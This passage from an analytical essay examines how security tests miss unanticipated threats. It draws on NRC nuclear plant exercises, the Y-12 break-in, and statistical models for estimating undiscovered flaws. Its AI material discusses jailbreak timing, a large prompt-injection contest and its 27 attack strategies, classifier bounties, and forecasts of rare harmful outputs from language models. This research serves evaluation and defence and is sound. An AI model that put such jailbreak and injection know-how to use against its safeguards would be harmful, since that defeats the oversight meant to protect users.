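The NRC does know about drones, and since 2024 it has required plants to report any that fly overhead. NRC's *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2025) notes that guards have no authority to shoot drones down and that the plants are hardened structures. Lyman says the agency has never required defences against attack by jets or drones. The NRC appears to have accepted this risk.

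The scoring rules also favour tactics that the planners expected. If guards win with tactics that are not in the plant's plan, inspectors can call the result "indeterminate" rather than a pass. That is reasonable if the aim is to test the plan, but guards facing a surprise attack would have to improvise.

A rule proposed in June 2026 could change what counts as a successful attack. Lyman says that under the rule, attackers could cause a meltdown as severe as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident without the NRC counting it as sabotage, as long as projected radiation doses to the public stayed within set limits. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) describes the aim as reducing regulatory burden while keeping security adequate.

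Plants are also gaining more control over the exercises. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records the commissioners' decision in April to give plants a larger role in writing scenarios. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC plans only to observe one exercise run by each plant. Its staff had recommended two exercises per inspection, partly because a single one might test "only a narrow attack vector". The staff also noted that exercises run by plants lack three existing protections against conflicts of interest: independent mock attackers, standardised equipment and scenarios written by the NRC.

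The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says the new inspections will serve the same basic goals with about half the resources. Lyman thinks plants running their own exercises will have too many chances to arrange a win. Even at an honest plant, though, planners would tend to write scenarios about attacks they had already prepared for.

### The break-in at Y-12

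On 28 July 2012 three peace activists broke into the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. They cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds highly enriched uranium before any guard saw them in person. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. The complex belongs to the Department of Energy (DOE), so the NRC's exercises did not cover it.

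Y-12 had built fences, alarms and cameras to stop this kind of intrusion, and the alarms went off when the activists broke in. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes what went wrong next. One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another had the intruders on camera and did not notice them. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive stayed in the patrol vehicle answering a phone call, and noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender.

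Besides these failed controls, Y-12 had unrepaired flaws. A fixed camera covering the place where the activists got in had been out of order for about six months. Managers received a daily list of broken equipment, but they relied on temporary substitutes, such as sending a guard to look, and let the repairs wait. Y-12 had also accepted the risk of leaving out an extra barrier around the building, a decision that some officials attributed to cost and another to the strength of the building's other security.

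Y-12's own checks had been reassuring because they were narrow. In May of that year, a review found that the site's systems had a high probability of detecting intruders. This was apparently correct, but the review covered only the alarms, not how guards would respond to them. When staff tested security equipment, they checked that each device was sending a signal, not that all its features worked. One feature that had stopped working would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the security zone. The site's good ratings were based on its contractors' assessments of themselves.

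Guards could sometimes see a test in advance. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report*, after the break-in an inspector found a copy of a security test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before some of the guards were due to take it. Someone had emailed the questions out for comment without detailed instructions to keep them secret. A good score might therefore have shown only that the guards had read the test beforehand.

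### The case for limits

A test without limits would often be dangerous or illegal. Mock attackers can't use live ammunition at a reactor, and a penetration tester who deletes a hospital's records does real harm. Some limits only slightly reduce what a test can find. Gray Swan, whose instructions to professional testers were one of the five sets that Feffer and colleagues used, forbade destructive actions but asked testers to record whether they could have carried them out.

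The need for permission can restrict a test more severely. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies to let them attack closed models, received no reply and left those models out. They were right to do so, but it meant most of their evidence came from models with public weights.

Inspection time also limits what a test can find. NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) puts the existing mock-attack inspection at about 393 hours of inspectors' time per plant and the staff's proposed version at 144 to 208. If a regulator has time for only one or two scenarios per visit, it has to leave out most possible attacks.

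Fixed limits also make results easier to compare. If mock attackers at one plant could bring anything they liked and those at another could not, a difference in results might reflect the attackers rather than the guards. The Pentagon's assessments have this problem because the strength of the red teams has changed over the years. For AI models, Feffer and colleagues warn against comparing success rates from exercises that used different instructions.

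It also makes sense to test the most likely threats first. NRC staff plan to limit how many features of the design basis threat a scenario can combine, using a scoring method the industry is developing. They argue that intelligence about the most probable methods of attack will make exercises more realistic, and that a private guard force can reasonably be asked to defend against only so much. These drills still reveal weaknesses that inspectors cannot see in written plans. But a drill based on a list of likely threats cannot show that the list is wrong, as it was in 2001. The NRC leaves that to analysts who follow terrorist and criminal tactics around the world.

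Feffer and colleagues recommend that testers publish their instructions along with their results, or describe them in general terms if the exact wording could help an attacker. Readers could then see which harms nobody asked the testers to look for.

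## Whether discovery rates can measure the gap

The number of flaws attackers find in a released product depends on how much they search as well as on the product. A higher number therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the designers' threat model left out more, even though nobody tells attackers which harms to look for. A program with ten flaws and a thousand people hunting for them can produce more reports than one with a hundred flaws that nobody examines. Researchers have borrowed methods from ecology and reliability engineering to separate the effect of search effort from the number of flaws, but each method works only under particular assumptions.

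### Time to the first success

The simplest measure is the time or money an attacker spends before an attack works, such as the seven hours a UK expert needed to jailbreak a leading model. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) describes a version for AI agents. For each harmful request, testers try a list of attack strategies one at a time and record which one works first, or that none did within the budget. A discovery curve shows the share of requests on which the model has failed after one strategy, after two, and so on. The area under the curve is larger when jailbreaks come early. If two models both fail on 80% of requests after ten strategies, the one that usually fails at the first strategy will have a much larger area than the one that usually fails at the ninth.

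Testers can infer little about how many flaws remain from how quickly they find the first one. Suppose one program has a single flaw that takes an average of 10 hours to find, and another has 100 flaws that each take an average of 1,000 hours. If finds come at random and at a steady rate, testers will need an average of 10 hours to find a flaw in either program, but fixing that flaw leaves none in the first program and 99 in the second.

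The time to discovery also depends on what the attacker already knows, as with the UK institute's ten-minute jailbreak. A discovery curve built from a list of strategies leaves out any route not on the list.

### The shape of the discovery curve

If a product's flaws are running out, people should find them more and more slowly. Reliability engineers often use the Goel-Okumoto model, in which the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of flaws still hidden. At time t the rate is N × b × e^(−bt), where N is the number of flaws at the start and b is the discovery rate per remaining flaw.

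Suppose hunters find 40 flaws in a program's first year and 20 in its second. If the yearly number keeps halving, they will eventually find 80, so 20 are still hidden after two years. But if the program has thousands of flaws and half the hunters quit after the first year, the yearly numbers could be the same.

Rescorla fitted this kind of curve to 1,391 flaws from a US government database. The curve started at 31.3 finds a month and shrank with a time constant of 48.6 months, which implies a total of 31.3 × 48.6, or about 1,521 flaws, with only about 130 left to find. Rescorla did not trust the decline, though, because the data covered only a few years. Flaws in recent programs had not had time to grow old, so old flaws looked scarcer than they were.

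The decline mostly disappeared when Rescorla looked at narrower groups. None of four operating-system versions showed a significant trend, and the data for Windows NT 4.0 were so irregular that Rescorla could not fit the curve. When flaws introduced from 1997 to 2000 were grouped by year, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. If the discovery rate never falls, the model gives no finite total, so the same records are compatible with both about 130 hidden flaws and an effectively unlimited number.

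More data can also change the estimated trend. Ozment added a note to *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* telling readers to replace its trend analysis with a later one by Ozment and Schechter. The larger dataset showed that OpenBSD's flaws had started to run out later, and more slowly, than Ozment first estimated.

Researchers also disagree about which curve to use. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) tested the existing models on web browsers and concluded that some should be rejected outright. A straight line did best while a browser was young, a period that *An empirical methodology to evaluate vulnerability discovery models* (2014) puts at the first 6 to 12 months. After that, S-shaped curves, which rise quickly and then level off, did better. Because a straight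 line never levels off, it can't provide an estimate of total vulnerabilities in that early period, when developers would most like one.

### Overlap between searchers

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate the number of flaws in a system if two people search separately. The estimated total is N = n1 × n2 / m, where n1 and n2 are the numbers of flaws each person finds and m is the number both find.

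Suppose Ana finds 20 flaws and Ben finds 15, with 6 in common. Ben has found 6 of Ana's 20, or 30%. If he has also found 30% of all the flaws, there are 50 in total (20 × 15 / 6). Together they have found 29 different flaws, so about 21 remain undiscovered. Chapman's formula, a standard correction for small numbers, gives a total of 47.

Now suppose the program has 100 flaws, 20 easy to find and 80 hard. Ana finds 12 easy flaws and 8 hard ones, and Ben finds 9 easy and 6 hard. By chance they would share about 5.4 of the easy flaws (12 × 9 / 20) and 0.6 of the hard ones (8 × 6 / 80), or 6 in total. The formula still gives 50 flaws, because Ana's total, Ben's total and the overlap are unchanged. That estimate implies 21 unseen flaws, but there are actually 71.

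The table compares this case with two other common problems. All the numbers are invented, and the overlaps are expected values.

| What happens | Ana finds | Ben finds | Both find | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flaw is equally easy to find | 20 | 15 | 6 | 50 | 50 |
| Both look mostly in the same easy places | 20 | 15 | 6 | 50 | 100 |
| The owner repairs 10 of Ana's flaws before Ben starts | 20 | 12 | 3 | 80 | 50 |
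| Ben's list also includes 15 flaws that do not exist | 20 | 30 | 6 | 100 | 50 |

Ben can't find a flaw that has been repaired before he looks, so repairs shrink the overlap and make the estimate too high. Invented flaws also raise the estimate, because they lengthen Ben's list without adding to the overlap. This matters now that people submit so many AI-written reports. The estimate also depends on someone's judgment about which findings match. If one of the six matches turns out to be two different flaws, the estimated total rises from 50 to 60.

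Ana and Ben cannot detect the problem of easy places from their own lists. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that the classical estimates are too low when some things are easier to catch than others, and that the total always depends on an assumption the data cannot test. A flaw that neither searcher could ever find has no effect on the figures. If both searchers share the designers' blind spot, the estimate will leave out the flaws that matter most here.

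Two people can tend to find the same flaws even when they search separately. Rescorla's analysis assumed that researchers would mostly find different flaws because they examine different parts of a program. In a 2004 mailing-list exchange about the paper, a critic objected that long experience suggested the opposite, and Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. If many bug hunters now use the same AI model, the formula will probably underestimate how many flaws remain.

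Different search methods can produce the opposite error. With the OpenMRS counts, the formula would give about 152,000 flaws from the results of static analysis and exploratory testing, but at most about 285 from those of the two kinds of manual testing.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture for decades to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a design. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues, who introduced this use, applied it to 13 review sessions for which nobody knew the true number of defects, so they could not check whether the estimates were right. Theodoro mentions a recent attempt to use the same method to estimate how complete AI security audits are, treating each audit approach as a separate searcher.

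### Kinds seen only once

A naturalist who has caught 1,000 insects can estimate the chance that the next one will be a new species by counting the species caught only once. If there are 12, the chance is about 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%, by the Good-Turing estimate. This works because a species caught once was nearly missed, so many such species suggest that the naturalist missed others.

Böhme (2018) applied the idea to fuzzers in *STADS*. In one example, the "species" were the different paths that inputs took through an image-reading program. After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared only once. The chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, or one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million, or one new path every 15 minutes.

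Without the estimate, a tester could only look at the time since the last new path appeared. That is a poor guide because the discovery rate it implies could change ten-thousandfold within seconds.

Böhme also estimated the total number of paths by adding f1² / (2 × f2) to the number already found, where f1 is the number of paths seen once and f2 the number seen twice. At 12 hours, with 4,944 paths found and 70 seen twice, the formula gives about 6,370, and at 24 hours it gives about 5,200. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate was apparently almost 1,000 too high and the 24-hour estimate about 200 too low. Böhme tested the methods on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that they generally did well and improved as the fuzzer ran longer.

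A new path is usually harmless. If testers have found no errors, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats the Good-Turing figure as an upper limit on the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input will expose an error. The limit applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. A fuzzer might show that a website's login page has almost no residual risk, but it can't test whether an attacker could get a new password by phoning the help desk.

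The estimate can also go wrong when discoveries come in groups. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give the example of a program whose hundredth input reaches a large unexplored section. The number of program parts seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing estimate rises from 0.04 to more than 10, though a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one part seen only once, 3 out of 100, and get 0.03. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the ordinary estimate's.

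Learning from earlier attempts causes the opposite error. Many fuzzers create new inputs by altering ones that have already reached new code, so their chance of finding a particular flaw rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates were far too low for these fuzzers. An engineer who relied on them might stop too early, because reaching the intended level of safety would take a search many times longer.

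Human attackers learn as they go, and one break-in often exposes many flaws at once. Both could cause errors in an estimate based on the flaws they find, and nobody seems to know which error would be larger.

### Forecasts of rare AI failures

An AI model can behave well in thousands of tests and still fail once millions of people use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from a small sample. They started from the fact that a model's answers to the same prompt vary, so each prompt has some probability of producing the harmful answer, even if it is only one in a million.

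The researchers found that if p is the highest probability among n prompts, then −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with log n. They used the ten highest probabilities in a sample to extend this trend to larger numbers of prompts. In their main tests, an AI model wrote requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were.

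Even a forecast accurate only to within a factor of ten would be useful to a developer whose tests had found nothing. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers looked for a telling keyword anywhere in the answer and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one prompt would work on more than half of attempts.

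*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends risk estimates to unseen prompts in a similar way. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, for instance, a model that receives 10,000 prompts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000) of receiving at least one dangerous prompt.

All these forecasts depend on future prompts being like those in the sample. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model, but they did not study this. They also had to name the harmful behaviour before they could measure it, so their method can show that a harm the developer foresaw is more likely than the tests suggested, but it cannot reveal a harm that nobody has thought of.

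### Effort, pay and repairs

To tell whether a product has become safer, researchers need to know how hard people searched for flaws, and they rarely do. Rescorla's only measure of effort was the number of flaws found, which was also what he was trying to explain. Anthropic had the same problem with the bounty it ran to test its jailbreak classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company estimated total hours from when participants were active, then adjusted the estimate to match what some of them reported in a survey. People may have overstated their hours, which would make the classifiers look harder to break than they were.

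The number of flaws found per hour of searching also depends on the searchers' tools and pay. Better tools, such as the AI that bug hunters now use on curl, speed up discovery, and pay changes who takes part. Either can change the discovery rate a great deal while the defenders' blind spots stay the same.

Criminals and intelligence agencies have little reason to report the vulnerabilities they find, so public data underrepresents the attackers who matter most to a threat model. A low rate of published discoveries might only mean that the finders kept quiet. Publicity, by contrast, can raise the rate, as it may have done for Android's Stagefright component.

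The product also keeps changing. Companies fix reported flaws, which lowers the count even if nobody improves the threat model, and add new code, which raises it. *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2012) criticises earlier researchers for treating every version of a program as one product and for not defining a vulnerability. The US national database, for example, lists flaws that the software's makers do not class as vulnerabilities. AI companies can change a hosted model or its filters at any time, so two jailbreaks found a month apart may have worked against different defences.

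### Attempts, successes and routes

The number of successful attacks can keep rising even when attackers have stopped finding new routes. Suppose a single trick works once in every 30 attempts. It will work about 100 times in 3,000 attempts and about 1,000 times in 30,000. A graph of successes against attempts will climb in a straight line for as long as people keep trying, even though every success uses the same trick.

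Successes in the large prompt-injection contest rose in roughly this way. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. In each of the four groups that covered the most scenarios, one person had contributed every attack.

In the contest, the estimated chance of finding a new kind of attack depends heavily on what counts as a new kind. If every different text counts as its own kind for each model and scenario, each of the 8,648 successes appeared only once in 271,588 attempts. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt will reveal something new is then 3.2%, the same as the contest's overall success rate. But the researchers also sorted the attacks into 27 strategies. If each strategy counts as a kind, the estimate would be 27 in 271,588, or 0.01%, even if every strategy had appeared only once.

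Both figures are correct, but the first mostly measures how many ways an attack can be reworded, and the second can hardly reflect anything new because the list of strategies was fixed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that researchers often report attack success rates without deciding what the rates are meant to measure. It distinguishes errors in measurement from a poorly defined concept, and more data helps only with the errors.

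Timm and colleagues tried to discount repetition in their jailbreak tests. They compared the building blocks in each pair of jailbreaks and calculated how many completely different jailbreaks the set was equivalent to. By their formula, ten equally weighted jailbreaks with nothing in common count as ten, and ten made of the same blocks count as one. If every pair overlaps by half, the ten count as only about 1.8. This measures variety better than a raw count, though two jailbreaks made of different blocks may still exploit the same weakness.

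Some reported successes are false positives. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test in which an automatic scorer counted many refusals as jailbreaks because they quoted the harmful phrase. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts work. A typical simple scorer catches 90% of these, or 45, but also flags 30% of the 950 failures, or 285. Only 45 of its 330 reported jailbreaks are real, about one in seven. If the model became safer and only 10 attempts worked, the same scorer would still report about 306 jailbreaks.

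### Checking finds against the threat model

Even a perfect count of distinct flaws would combine blind spots with failed controls, accepted risks and known flaws that haven't been repaired. Two companies might each receive ten valid reports a month. One might already have eight of the flaws on its repair list, while nobody at the other had considered eight of theirs. The discovery rates are the same, but only the second company has much reason to doubt its threat model.

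The estimates of unseen flaws have the same limitation. The formula would give the same result whether the 21 flaws that Ana and Ben missed were all ordinary coding mistakes of a kind the designers had planned for or included an attack route that nobody at the company had imagined.

A discovery rate can measure the gap only if someone compares each reported flaw with a threat model written before the report. The comparison also needs a list of the risks the company had accepted and the flaws it already knew about. Even then, the comparison would cover only flaws that people had found and reported.

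The data behind these estimates do not allow this comparison. Rescorla's records describe the flaws and the versions of the software they affected, but not what its makers had anticipated. Böhme counted paths through programs, and Jones and colleagues measured harms they had chosen themselves.

The prompt-injection contest comes closer, because Dziemian and colleagues fixed what the attacker could see and control, and what counted as a success. But those were the contest's assumptions, not the threat models of the companies whose AI models were attacked. The researchers derived the 27 strategies only from the participants' attacks. The most effective strategy worked in 4.3% of the attempts that used it, but the data don't show which companies had prepared for it.
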